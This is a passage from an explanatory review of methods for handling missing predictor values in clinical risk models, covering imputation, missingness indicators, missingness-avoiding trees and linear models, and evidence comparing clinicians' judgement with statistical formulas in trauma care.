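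Mühlemann and colleagues tested whether keeping the range is worthwhile. They hid some of the measurements of 359 women from a clinic in Bern, then tried to recover the ten-year cardiovascular risk that SCORE2, a European calculator, gives with complete inputs. Their main score is lower, and so better, when a forecast puts more of its probability close to the right answer.

| Method | Total cholesterol missing | Total and HDL cholesterol missing | Both cholesterols and blood pressure missing |
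|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all the women | 0.145 | 0.395 | 0.547 |
| MICE, averaged into one risk | 0.153 | 0.383 | 0.526 |
| Single estimate from the known values | 0.142 | 0.355 | 0.483 |
| Range of estimates from the known values | 0.100 | 0.256 | 0.352 |
| Range of risks from MICE | 0.101 | 0.257 | 0.346 |

Keeping the range made far more difference than the choice of imputation method. When only total cholesterol was missing, MICE reduced to a single estimate did slightly worse than the plain average. However, these estimates were judged against the calculator's own output, and nobody followed the women to see who developed heart disease. Keeping the range also doesn't help enough in every case. For an invented 60-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 150 and a true SCORE2 risk of 11.2%, the single estimates were between 7.7% and 8.5%, and only the most extreme draws came close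 to the true risk.

*Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model* (Hoogland, Barreveld and colleagues) points out that methods built for whole datasets do not transfer directly to a single new patient. According to *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025), most imputation software cannot save a fitted model for later use, and the standard MICE package partly refits its model at each call, which is too slow for live care.

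### Predicting without an estimate

A model can use the fact that haemoglobin is missing instead of estimating its value. A missingness indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when a value is absent. The developer still enters a placeholder, such as the average, and the model learns a correction to apply alongside it. If past patients without a haemoglobin test were mostly well, the correction might be −0.6, which would lower the invented patient's risk from 46% to 32%.

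A clinician can read that correction as a line in the formula, and in this case should object to it. In the old records, a blank meant that nobody had ordered the test. Here the team has ordered it and is waiting for the result, so the blank is no longer reassuring. An indicator that distinguished "not ordered" from "pending" would avoid this mistake, if the training data recorded the difference.

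Treating "missing" as a category works in much the same way but needs no placeholder. A score might give separate points for a haemoglobin under 9, from 9 to 12, over 12 and "not measured". Chen and colleagues recommend a separate value for a missing P/F ratio, because it distinguishes untested patients from those whose measured ratio was 323. The extra category is as easy to read as the rest of the score, but everyone without a result gets the same points, however ill they look.

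M-GAM, which Hayden McTavish, Jon Donnelly, Margo Seltzer and Cynthia Rudin published in 2024, addresses that weakness. It is an additive model like those of Chen and colleagues, but it can also change the weight of one feature when another is missing. In the invented example, it might add 0.4 for a fast pulse if there is no haemoglobin result. Imputation produced the same shift in weight for blood pressure, but M-GAM learns it directly from the outcomes. With 20 features there are 20 indicators and 380 ways for one feature's absence to alter another's weight, and nobody could read a model that used them all, so M-GAM penalises every term it keeps. McTavish and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than that of earlier methods, with far fewer terms than imputation or a full set of indicators needed.

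Trees have two methods of their own. One is the surrogate split, which confused some of the French respondents. Suppose a tree splits patients at a haemoglobin of 11. During training, the algorithm looks for the feature and cut-off that best reproduce that split, and finds that lactate above 4 sends 80% of patients the same way. A new patient with no haemoglobin result is then sent down a branch based on lactate. The clinician can see this substitution, and can take warning from the fact that the two splits disagreed for one past patient in five.

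The second method is a learned default branch. During training, the algorithm sends all the patients with a missing value left, then right, and keeps whichever direction gives better predictions (Chen and Cummings, 2025, *To impute or not to impute*). In a single tree, anyone can follow the resulting instruction, such as "if there is no result, go left". The reason for the direction is less obvious, since it may reflect which patients doctors chose to test when the training data were collected. XGBoost normally uses default branches too, but its many trees are too complicated to follow. In its linear mode, it instead treats missing values as zero, so "handles missing data automatically" can describe two very different methods.

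A post-hoc explanation does not restore the readability that the clinician has lost. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of imputation method changes SHAP values, and that the method with the best predictions does not necessarily give the most accurate explanations. Running XGBoost directly on incomplete data could seriously distort the explanations compared with imputing first. A model can therefore handle missing values natively and still be hard to interpret.

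### When the gap carries information

Indicators, categories and default branches work because doctors order tests for reasons. The largest demonstration is *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), which covered 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the 272 laboratory tests studied (86%), the presence of an order, whatever the result, was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to for the other 22, which included cholesterol and other tests typical of routine check-ups.

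The timing of a test often predicted survival better than its result. Agniel and colleagues compared models that used a test's result with models that used its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test. Of the 174 tests where either improved on age, sex and race, timing predicted better in 118, or 68%. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, for example, had a three-year survival of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with a high count at that hour. This is because doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried, and most of the people they test then are already in hospital.

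These were deliberately simple models with one kind of test each. They do not show that timing would beat a full set of results, and predicting three-year survival is very different from making a decision in a resuscitation room. But a model that uses such patterns depends on doctors' judgement, so using it to advise the same doctors would be circular.

The signal a model borrows from clinicians' ordering decisions can also disappear. Chen and colleagues could predict almost perfectly which intensive care patients had no sodium result (AUROC about 0.99), largely from whether bilirubin was also missing, because laboratories sell tests in panels and every panel with bilirubin includes sodium. If a hospital changes its panels, or starts running the same blood tests on every patient on arrival, a measured value no longer indicates that someone was worried. Agniel and colleagues list other things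 that alter ordering, including payment rules, laboratory automation and campaigns against unnecessary tests. A model that relies on the old pattern will keep applying its correction, and the clinician will see no sign of the error on the screen.

Digitale and colleagues left indicators out of their comparison for this reason, and they advise hospitals that use native handling to monitor patterns of missing data for changes. A readable model helps because staff who know that the admission routine has changed can find the "not measured" line and question it. A default branch in XGBoost is hard to find, so staff would have to notice the predictions getting worse.

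Users can leave unmeasured values out of what they give a language model, which may seem to avoid the problem. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, tested whether such models use the fact that values are missing. They gave the laboratory results of 500 coronary care patients to open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and asked for the probability of death in hospital. They scored the answers by log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.69.

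Writing "Not measured" beside each absent test made almost no difference on average. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.533 without the labels and 0.534 with them, where lower is better. Asking the model to work out what the gaps might mean worsened its score to 0.568, while telling it that doctors often omit tests for stable patients improved it to 0.426. The researchers therefore supplied the useful knowledge, and the same instruction would mislead the model in a hospital where tests are missing for other reasons. Adding 50 example patients to the prompt greatly helped the smallest model but slightly worsened the 14-billion-parameter model's score, apparently because the examples made models overconfident that very sick patients would die. All of these models are small compared with the leading systems of late 2026, which may not share the failure to interpret gaps unaided.

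### The case for imputing

One good reason statisticians recommend imputation is that discarding incomplete patients or variables throws away real measurements. Janssen, Donders and colleagues (2010), in *Missing covariate data in medical research*, used records of 804 patients with a suspected clot in a deep vein. They deleted between 10% and 90% of values and built a model from what remained. With multiple imputation, of which MICE is one form, the estimated AUROC was 0.88. Discarding incomplete patients gave 0.77, and dropping D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, gave 0.65. They answer the complaint that imputation invents data by saying that its purpose is to keep observed data in the analysis, such as the calf measurement and history of a patient with no D-dimer result.

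That study concerned building a model rather than using one, and the researchers deleted values "at random" in the technical sense, which suits multiple imputation. It also did not test filling in missing values with the average. *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (2021), a Utrecht study, tested this at the point of prediction. It reports a calibration slope of 1.01 for imputation from the patient's other values and 0.92 for the average. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme. The advantage was larger when the software could also use facts outside the risk formula. Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models*, likewise recommend multiple imputation in live use and found it most helpful when several values were missing.

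Imputation also depends on local practice, so it can work less well when a model moves to a new hospital, just as an indicator can. In the first of these Utrecht studies, calibration worsened when the stored averages came from an outside group of patients.

The advantage over the average also does not always hold. In *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values*, Berkelmans, Read and colleagues (2022) found that filling gaps with the median (the middle value among patients) did about as well as complex methods in cardiovascular models, unless the missing value was a dominant predictor such as age. This fits the arithmetic of the invented example, since a better estimate improves the prediction only if the missing feature has a large weight and the known features are closely related to it. Age carries much of the weight in cardiovascular risk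 and is almost never missing. Haemoglobin has a large weight in a bleeding patient, but it may be only loosely related to the other signs in the first minutes.

The broadest comparison on hospital records only partly supports imputation. Digitale and colleagues took 1,220 episodes of children on ventilators in intensive care, filled in the gaps to make a complete dataset, and then deleted values in different patterns to produce 300 incomplete versions. They tested six ways of handling the gaps when predicting whether a child would come off the ventilator successfully, then did the same for blood pressure. Carrying the last measured value forward, the simplest method based on the patient's own data, generally did best. It also had the smallest error in the filled-in values, followed by random forest imputation.

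For the ventilator outcome, boosted trees that handled missing values natively or had them filled with averages came close to the best method on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the outcome. Filling with averages did worse in a linear model. Random forest imputation had the best AUROC until the proportion of missing values doubled. The amount of missing data affected performance more than the reason it was missing. Digitale and colleagues had filled the original gaps partly from earlier and later values, which may have favoured carrying values forward. However, that method was still among the best when they checked only values that had been present from the start.

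A carried-forward value, such as "haemoglobin 12.5, measured 40 minutes ago", is also easy for a clinician to read. But carrying it forward assumes that the patient is stable or that staff would have measured again. That is reasonable for a child on a ventilator who is tested often, but it can be dangerous for a bleeding adult. Figueiredo and colleagues found that haemoglobin dropped from 12.5 at the scene to 9.6 at the hospital, which would raise the risk in the invented model from 49% to 80%.

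### What developers do in practice

Few developers seem to weigh these options. Chen and Cummings surveyed 70 people who work with machine learning (32 graduate students, 20 academics and 18 people in industry). To avoid attracting specialists, they did not mention missing data when recruiting. They asked how respondents would handle a table of 10,000 rows and 100 columns in which ten columns were missing 10% of their values. Half mentioned a simple fill, most often the average, and 23% a more advanced method. When 30 columns were missing 30% of their values, 37% mentioned a simple fill and 36% an advanced one.

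About 80% of respondents never mentioned investigating why the values were missing. Only six said they understood all three of Rubin's categories of missing data and their practical implications, and just one of those six brought up the reasons for the missing values when describing what they would do. Twenty-seven had used algorithms that accept missing values, but only six proposed one. Three said that so many values were missing that the data might not support a trustworthy model.

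People answering a short question about an imaginary table may be less careful than they would be at work, and the questions had nothing to do with medicine. But published studies of clinical models seem to show the same neglect. Chen and Cummings cite a review of 152 machine-learning studies of clinical prediction, of which 56 reported nothing about missing data and only seven suggested why data were missing.

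### How far statisticians and clinicians disagree

Developers most often replace a missing value with the average. The two groups are closer on this practice than they appear, since neither favors it. Most French respondents dismissed it, and the statistical case for imputation is largely a case for estimating the missing value from the patient's other values instead.

Part of the remaining dispute is about presentation. Clinicians who reject an imputed haemoglobin value might accept a model that gives extra weight to blood pressure instead. The two can be the same calculation, but the second visibly uses a value that a nurse measured. None of these studies tested whether clinicians would accept it.

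The conflict is over what a doctor is entitled to do with a good prediction. Statistical comparisons treat the missing value as unavailable and measure which method is most accurate across many patients. A clinician can often obtain the value, and the Dutch participants mostly wanted to. Imputation cannot recover the true value, but it can help a clinician decide whether to wait for it. In the invented example, the risk runs from 21% to 91% across the plausible values of haemoglobin. If the team calls for blood at any risk above 20%, it can call now, because the result is unlikely to change the decision. If its threshold is 50%, the decision depends on the missing value, whichever imputation method is used.

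## Training models to need only the values that were measured

The methods described so far deal with missing values after the model has been built. A developer can also train the model so that it seldom needs a value that nobody measured. The group at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg that led the French survey has developed several such models.

### Counting how often a model needs a missing value

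Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, measure the problem with a quantity called missingness reliance. For a model h and a patient x, they define it as:

ρ(h, x) = 1 if computing h(x) requires at least one feature that is missing for x, and 0 otherwise

The reliance of the whole model, ρ(h), is the average of this number over all patients, which is the share of patients whose prediction needs at least one unmeasured value. An imputed value counts as unmeasured, however good the estimate is.

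The features a prediction needs depend on the form of the model. A regression needs every feature with a non-zero weight, while a tree needs only those on the patient's path from the first split to the final group. A combination of many trees relies on missing values if even one value is missing on any of the patient's paths. This includes splits where XGBoost sends the patient down a default branch because the value is missing, so a model can handle missing values natively and still have a high reliance on them.

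Suppose 40 of 100 trauma patients are missing only a haemoglobin result, and 30 of those 40 have a systolic pressure under 100. The hypothetical regression from the previous section uses haemoglobin for every patient, so it lacks a value it needs for all 40, and its reliance is 40%. The hypothetical tree checks haemoglobin only when blood pressure is normal, so it lacks a needed value for only the other 10, and its reliance is 10%.

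Stempfle and colleagues train their models to minimise:

average prediction error + α × ρ(h)

The number α sets how heavily training penalizes reliance on missing values. When α is zero, there is no penalty and training is ordinary. When α is 0.1, cutting reliance by ten percentage points is worth as much as cutting the average error by 0.01. When α is very high, training reduces reliance on missing values at almost any loss of accuracy.

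This measure of reliance is crude because it doesn't distinguish a patient with one missing value from a patient with ten, or a missing value that could barely change the predicted risk from one that could triple it.

### Rules that more than one measurement can settle

The idea began with MINTY, a model made of either-or rules. *MINTY* (Stempfle and Johansson, 2023), a preprint of a paper published in 2024, illustrates the model with an invented patient called Anna. The model predicts how much her score will change over two years on ADAS13, a test of cognitive function in which a higher score means worse function.

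| Rule | Points if true | Anna's values | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a short cognitive test is 26 or less, OR she has an Alzheimer's diagnosis | +4 | Score of 24, no diagnosis | +4 |
| Tau protein is 191 or less, OR phosphorylated tau is 17 or less | −5.2 | Tau of 170, phosphorylated tau missing | −5.2 |
| Married | +3 | Missing | 0 |

The second rule is true if either of its parts is true, so Anna's tau result is enough to make it true, and her missing phosphorylated tau doesn't matter. If her tau were 250, the tau part would be false, and the rule would depend on the missing value.

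Anna's total is −1.2, which predicts a slight improvement. But her marital status is missing, and the model has counted it as zero. If she is married, her total is +1.8, which predicts a slight decline. The either-or rule removed one of the two gaps, but her prediction still relies on a missing value.

During training, MINTY adds one rule at a time, choosing the rule that best corrects the current errors after accounting for penalties. The penalty on a rule rises with its weight, the number of features in it, and how often missing values leave it undetermined. A setting called γ controls the penalty for missing values, much as α does in the later work.

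Adding an alternative to a rule can also make the rule harder to evaluate when values are missing. In data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running dementia study, the model with γ at zero included the rule "tau is 191.1 or less, or hippocampal volume is at least 7,721". The hippocampus is a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. With a higher γ, MINTY kept only the hippocampal condition. If a patient has a small hippocampus and no tau result, the shorter rule is false, but the longer one is undetermined.

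Stempfle and Johansson evaluated the models by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. On the ADNI data, MINTY's R² fell only from 0.64 to 0.62 as its reliance on missing values fell from 40% to zero. XGBoost had an R² of 0.58 and a reliance of 55%. MINTY could avoid relying on missing values with little loss in R² here because age, sex and cognitive test scores were nearly always recorded.

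The result was very different for data on life expectancy across countries, from which the researchers had deleted 10% of values at random. MINTY's R² was 0.91 with a reliance of 73% and 0.90 with a reliance of 61%. When they forced reliance to zero, R² fell to 0.00, because no rule could be determined to be true or false for every country, so the model predicted the same number for all of them.

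### Penalties for trees and linear models

Stempfle and colleagues extended the approach to more familiar models. The algorithm for an ordinary decision tree adds one split at a time, choosing the feature and cut-off that best separate patients with the outcome from those without it. For a missingness-avoiding tree, the algorithm also penalises a split according to how many of the patients who reach it have no recorded value for its feature.

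Suppose a brain scan would separate patients slightly better than a memory test, with an error score of 0.30 against 0.33, but 77% of the patients at that point in the tree have had no scan. A penalty of 0.1 times the share of patients who lack the feature raises the scan's score to 0.377, so the tree uses the memory test, which everyone has taken. Further down the tree, among patients who did badly on the memory test, almost everyone may have had a scan. The penalty is then close to zero, and the tree can use the scan.

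The linear version builds on the lasso, a standard method that penalises large weights and so drops weak features from the formula. Each feature's weight, ignoring its sign, is multiplied by:

λ + α × the feature's missing rate

Here λ is the ordinary lasso penalty. If λ is 0.1 and α is 1, a scan that 77% of patients lack has a penalty of 0.87, compared with 0.10 for a feature that is always measured. To enter the formula, the scan must therefore reduce the error almost nine times as fast per unit of weight as the always-measured feature must.

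Unlike a tree, a linear model cannot use a feature for some patients and ignore it for others. If the penalty removes the scan from the model, predictions no longer use it even for the 23% of patients who have had one. The linear penalty also counts missing values twice when a laboratory always reports two tests together. A patient who lacks one lacks both, so using the second test does not increase reliance.

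Stempfle and colleagues illustrate the advantage of trees by comparing two that diagnose cognitive impairment. The ordinary tree starts with hippocampal volume, which comes from an MRI scan that 77% of patients have not had, so its reliance on missing values is 77%. The missingness-avoiding tree uses the scan only for patients with a low cognitive score. Its reliance is zero, and its AUROC is 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree.

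This works because doctors order tests in sequence. In the example, the clinic records everyone's age, gives a cognitive test to everyone over 65, and scans everyone whose test is abnormal. A tree that checks age, then the test, then the scan will always have the values it needs. Some other patients have had scans for unrelated reasons, such as back problems, but the tree doesn't need those scans.

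Stempfle and colleagues prove that a tree has zero reliance if each feature it splits on is guaranteed to be recorded for the patients who reach that split. So if the outcome depends only on features with this guarantee, some model can have both zero reliance and the lowest possible error.

They argue that this condition is often roughly met in medicine, because a diagnosis is itself a doctor's decision based on tests ordered in sequence. That is plausible, but then the tree may be accurate because it reproduces the doctors' past reasoning, including any mistakes. The definition of haemorrhagic shock in the French survey has some of this problem, since a patient could meet it through a doctor's decision to transfuse.

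A second proposition covers values that are missing completely at random and independently of each other. In that case, reliance is at least the share of patients for whom the model uses a feature, multiplied by that feature's missing rate. For example, if a model uses a feature for every patient and 10% of that feature's values are missing, its reliance is at least 10%. Rearranging the splits can't bring reliance below this minimum, because the recorded data don't predict which values will be missing.

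### Results on six datasets

Stempfle and colleagues tested the models on six datasets. Only two of the four in their main comparison contain patients or survey participants. The ADNI task was to predict whether a person's diagnosis would change within two years, and the task for NHANES, an American national health survey, was to predict high blood pressure. The other two datasets cover countries (life expectancy) and applicants for credit secured on their homes (FICO). The table gives each model's AUROC, with its reliance in brackets.

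| Dataset | Ordinary regression | Missingness-avoiding linear model | Ordinary tree | Missingness-avoiding tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.720 (64.1%) | 0.684 (11.8%) | 0.727 (11.7%) | 0.741 (0.1%) |
| FICO | 0.791 (75.4%) | 0.758 (5.7%) | 0.738 (5.7%) | 0.738 (5.7%) |
| Life expectancy | 0.987 (63.4%) | 0.977 (21.0%) | 0.922 (18.3%) | 0.897 (12.3%) |
| NHANES | 0.851 (100%) | 0.845 (0.4%) | 0.823 (0.1%) | 0.824 (0.0%) |

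Reliance on missing values fell most in the linear models, by an average of 66 percentage points across the four datasets, compared with only 4.4 points in the trees. Ordinary trees already use few features for any one patient, so their reliance had little room to fall. A developer who wants low reliance could get most of the benefit by choosing an ordinary tree.

NHANES staff measured different things in different years and used several kinds of equipment for blood pressure. If a regression uses every version of a measurement, every participant will be missing at least one value. A regression trained to avoid missing values kept a few features that were nearly always present and lost almost no accuracy.

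The loss in performance is clearest on FICO, where the linear model's AUROC fell from 0.791 to 0.758 as its reliance on missing values fell from 75.4% to 5.7%. The penalty on missing values explains little of this drop, because the same linear version scored only 0.764 with the penalty switched off. Most of the loss must come from other differences in how the two models were fitted. The remaining 5.7% probably consists largely of applicants with no credit report, who would be missing almost every feature. When the researchers raised α far enough to remove even these cases, the AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

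The life expectancy data show the limit that the second proposition predicts. In one example, a tree that split first on adult mortality, which was missing for about 10% of records, had an AUROC of 0.90 and a reliance of 12%. When reliance was forced to zero, the tree had a single split, on whether the country was in Africa, and an AUROC of 0.67.

All these figures depend on how Stempfle and colleagues chose their models. They kept every candidate whose AUROC in cross-validation was at least 95% of the best, then chose the one with the lowest reliance. If the best candidate scored 0.80, one that scored 0.76 could be chosen. They report that the uncertainty ranges for AUROC overlapped in nearly all comparisons with ordinary models, but they used only five splits of each dataset, so the overlap doesn't show that AUROC didn't fall. Whether a loss of 0.04 is acceptable depends on the decision,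 and a hospital may want a stricter rule.

Results were mixed on the two remaining datasets. On records of children with sore throats, the linear model's reliance rose from 15.9% to 18.8%, while the tree's fell from about 8% to 4%. On breast cancer records, the linear model's reliance fell from 29.5% to zero, but its AUROC dropped by 0.034. The ordinary tree already had zero reliance on that dataset.

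The readable tree was also less accurate on ADNI than the models that were harder to read. It scored 0.741, while XGBoost scored 0.790 with a reliance of 61%. A missingness-avoiding combination of boosted trees scored 0.785 with a reliance of only 1.6%, but a clinician could not follow its calculation.

### When the missing value cannot change the answer

Counting the missing values along a patient's path through a decision tree can overstate how much the tree depends on them. Suppose a tree predicts shock only if haemoglobin is under 11 and systolic pressure is under 100, and it checks haemoglobin first. If a patient has no haemoglobin result, the tree can't evaluate the first split. But if the patient's systolic pressure is 130, the correct output is "no shock" whatever the haemoglobin is.

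McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, handle missing features by rewriting the tree as a short list of conditions, each sufficient for a "yes" or a "no". The rewritten tree gives an answer exactly when every possible value of the missing features would lead to the same answer. That answer is therefore what the original tree would have given with complete data, regardless of why the values are missing or which imputation method a hospital uses.

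They deleted half the values of each feature at random in four datasets, one of them on breast tumours. Without imputation, the rewritten trees could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as the same trees read from top to bottom. Rewriting the trees did not change their predictions, so it did not reduce accuracy. The gain also means that the reliance figures for trees in the previous table may be too high.

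The method works for yes-or-no answers, but clinicians often want the risk as a percentage. Two branches that both end in "yes" may have very different risks, as with the alert by Hamada and colleagues, so the missing value can still change the risk estimate.

Jin, Mazhude and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data*, take a similar approach that works with any model that has a decision threshold:

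1. Use MICE to fill in the patient's missing values 100 times.
2. Run the model on each completed version to get 100 risks.
3. If all 100 are on the same side of the threshold, treat the available data as sufficient. If not, the patient needs more measurements.

The researchers tested it on two random forests. One used 12 features to predict which heart surgery patients would need a ventilator for more than 24 hours, and the other used 35 features to predict death within ten years among American outpatients. They revealed each patient's features one at a time, starting with the most important. Half the features or fewer were enough for 86% of the surgical patients and 91% of the outpatients.

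Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are optimistic, because results on a ward do not arrive in order of importance. When they instead added tests from quickest to slowest, the prediction settled without a heart ultrasound for about 75% of the surgical patients.

A sufficient prediction can also be wrong, because it only matches the prediction the model would make with complete data. According to the article's table, only 57% of the patients the full surgical model flagged later needed prolonged ventilation. The article's text gives 94%, but only the lower figure fits the model's other results.

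Patients who needed more than half the features were harder to predict even with complete data. The AUROC in this group was 0.79 for ventilation and 0.46 for death, compared with 0.89 and 0.87 for everyone else. Part of this gap comes from how the group is selected, because patients need many features mainly when their risk is close to the threshold, and people with nearly the same risk are hard for any model to rank.

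Requiring all 100 risks to agree is strict. Suppose a team calls for blood at any risk above 20%, and the invented trauma patient's risk runs from 21% to 91% across the plausible values of haemoglobin. About 2% of the random draws would put the risk below 20%. The chance that at least one of 100 draws does so is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, so the method would usually classify the haemoglobin result as needed. A team with a bleeding patient would do better to accept a 2% chance that the result would change its decision. The right cut-off depends on how much harm waiting would do, which is not part of the method.

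### A separate model for each set of measurements

Another way to use only measured values is to train a separate model for every combination of features that might be available, then use the one that matches each patient's record. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, most of which will occur in few or no past patients. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, such models usually did worse than averaging the 100 risks, and their accuracy fluctuated as features were added.

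Stempfle describes a compromise in which all the combinations share one set of weights, and each can add a few corrections. In the ADNI data, when three laboratory markers of Alzheimer's disease were missing, the weight on a PET brain scan went from −0.039 to −0.129, while the weight on age shrank almost to zero. A clinician can see from these corrections which measurements the model relies on when the markers are missing.

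*On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels in prediction* (2026), a simulation study, concludes that neither separate models for each missingness pattern nor missingness indicators are likely to suit most prediction problems, except perhaps those with large samples and many missing values. It also concludes that an averaged form of imputation is likely to come closest to a general standard. The study deliberately used extreme scenarios, and its conclusion does not cover missingness-avoiding models, but it suggests that using only measured values does not necessarily make predictions more accurate.

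### When the records or the hospital change

A model trained to avoid missing values learns which ones are usually missing, so it depends on the same values being missing in the training records as at the bedside. If it were trained on the Korean transfusion records, which have a haemoglobin value for every patient, it would use haemoglobin freely, but that value would be missing in the resuscitation room. To prevent this, developers would need to know when each result arrived and blank out any that came after the decision. None of the six datasets that Stempfle and colleagues used involved emergency decisions.

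Which values are missing can also change after training. If a clinic stops giving cognitive tests to everyone over 65, a tree that had zero reliance on missing values will start to encounter them at its second split. Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which missingness indicators and imputation share. If the tree is readable, though, a clinician can at least see which split lacks the value it needs.

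A model that avoids using missing values also gives up any information in the fact that they are missing. Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge that models with missingness indicators may predict better when missingness is informative. Some hospitals may prefer to give up that accuracy because clinicians' test-ordering habits change easily.

Incomplete training records can also change which features are most important in a model. Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, using data from 568 patients with blood in their urine, 201 of whom had bladder cancer. They deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of the values at random and compared each model's ten most important features before and after. Their method, CACTUS, uses a cut-off to label each feature's value "up" or "down", then finds the outcome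 group the patient most resembles.

When 30% of values were deleted, nine of CACTUS's top ten features stayed in its top ten, compared with six for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Among the 130 women, the gap narrowed to seven versus six. A random forest was more stable than CACTUS in the full group when stability was measured by the average change in each feature's importance. Some of the researchers work at Randox, a diagnostics company.

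Stable features reassure clinicians who want to know what a model depends on, but a model can use the same poor features every time. Deleting values at random is also a mild test of stability, since real missing values tend to cluster in certain patients and medical tests. Nobody appears to have measured how stable missingness-avoiding models are. They may be less stable than ordinary models when patterns of missing values change, because missing rates directly affect which features they choose.

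### What clinicians would make of these models

These models come closest to meeting the first requirement from the clinician surveys, that predictions be based on measured values. Stempfle argues that preferring them could spare patients a costly or invasive test, such as an MRI scan or a biopsy, that a doctor might otherwise order only to complete the model's inputs. But the 2025 paper measured only AUROC and reliance, and no clinician used the models. A doctor who already has a patient's scan may not trust a formula that leaves it out because most other patients lack one.

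Stempfle proposes testing the models with clinicians and extending them to records that build up over time. Another proposal is for a tree to stop at the first missing value and report the result for the group the patient has reached. This would reduce reliance to zero in any tree, but the answer could be almost useless. In the ADHERE tree for heart failure, for example, a patient without a blood urea nitrogen result would receive the average risk of everyone in the data. The Chalmers group does not appear to have published tests of these proposals.

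## Adding clinicians' own judgement to a prediction

A model that uses only measured values leaves out anything nobody records. A trauma doctor, for example, can see that a patient is grey and sweating and has stopped answering questions. The French respondents who asked for room for clinical examination had findings like these in mind. Doctors often call the judgement they form from such findings intuition or gestalt.

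Intuition in this sense covers two abilities. One is recognising patterns, as when a doctor who has treated hundreds of bleeding patients recognises the next one without working through a list of signs. Marsden interviewed trauma clinicians for a doctoral thesis and found that recognising the situation was key to good decisions. The other is picking up information that the model lacks, such as the facial and bodily cues described in *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness*. *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* also points out that a first impression is available immediately, while some sepsis scores have to wait for blood tests.

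Pattern recognition uses findings that could be recorded, so a model trained on enough past patients might learn to do it as well as a clinician or better. Clinicians can also notice findings that nobody records, and more training data cannot make up for those missing findings. Either ability can add noise, for example if a doctor reads the same signs differently at the end of a night shift.

### The case for the formula

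Psychologists have compared clinical judgement with statistical formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in almost all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that fixed rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which is evidence against the idea that talking to patients gives them an advantage.

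One reason a formula can be more accurate than a clinician is that it is consistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted simple formulas to the judgements of clinical psychologists and found that a psychologist's formula was usually more accurate than the psychologist. The formula used no extra information, but it weighted the same evidence the same way every time.

Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare in the data for it to include a weight for them. A trauma patient with haemophilia is a similar case. She may bleed dangerously from a modest injury, and a registry may contain very few patients like her.

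Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions to it, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. This supports overriding a model when the clinician knows a specific fact that the model lacks and that would clearly change the outcome, but it gives much less support to overriding it because of a general feeling about findings the model has already used.

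### Clinicians and models in emergencies

Much of this older evidence comes from tasks that didn't require action within minutes, such as interpreting psychological tests. The ShockMatrix studies, from the French trauma network, tested doctors and a model using incomplete information about incoming patients.

*Pilot deployment of a machine-learning enhanced prediction of need for hemorrhage resuscitation* describes an XGBoost model trained on 28,614 patients. The model uses nine facts that an ambulance crew can report, including the lowest blood pressure, the highest heart rate and a haemoglobin reading from a capillary sample. During development, the researchers replaced missing numbers with the average and added indicators to mark which values were missing.

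In the pilot, the doctor leading the trauma team entered the nine values in a smartphone app after the ambulance service called ahead, typically about half an hour before the patient arrived. The doctor could mark any value as unknown. The doctor then predicted, yes or no, whether the patient would need resuscitation for haemorrhage, defined almost exactly as shock was in the French survey. Doctors did not see the model's prediction. Entering the data took less than two minutes.

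The pilot covered 139 patients, 38.5% of those eligible. (The abstract gives 391 eligible patients and the results give 361, but only 361 fits the percentage.) Twenty-two patients needed resuscitation. The reported percentages imply that the doctors identified 14 of them and raised 24 false alarms, while the model identified 11 and raised 17.

The researchers' main measure was the F4 score, which counts one missed patient as heavily as 16 false alarms. They report 0.69 for the doctors and 0.49 for the model, although calculating the score from the doctors' other results gives 0.61. Either way, the difference comes from three patients, and the researchers did not design the pilot to determine which was better. The model's drop from 0.76 on registry data to 0.49 in the pilot is more striking.

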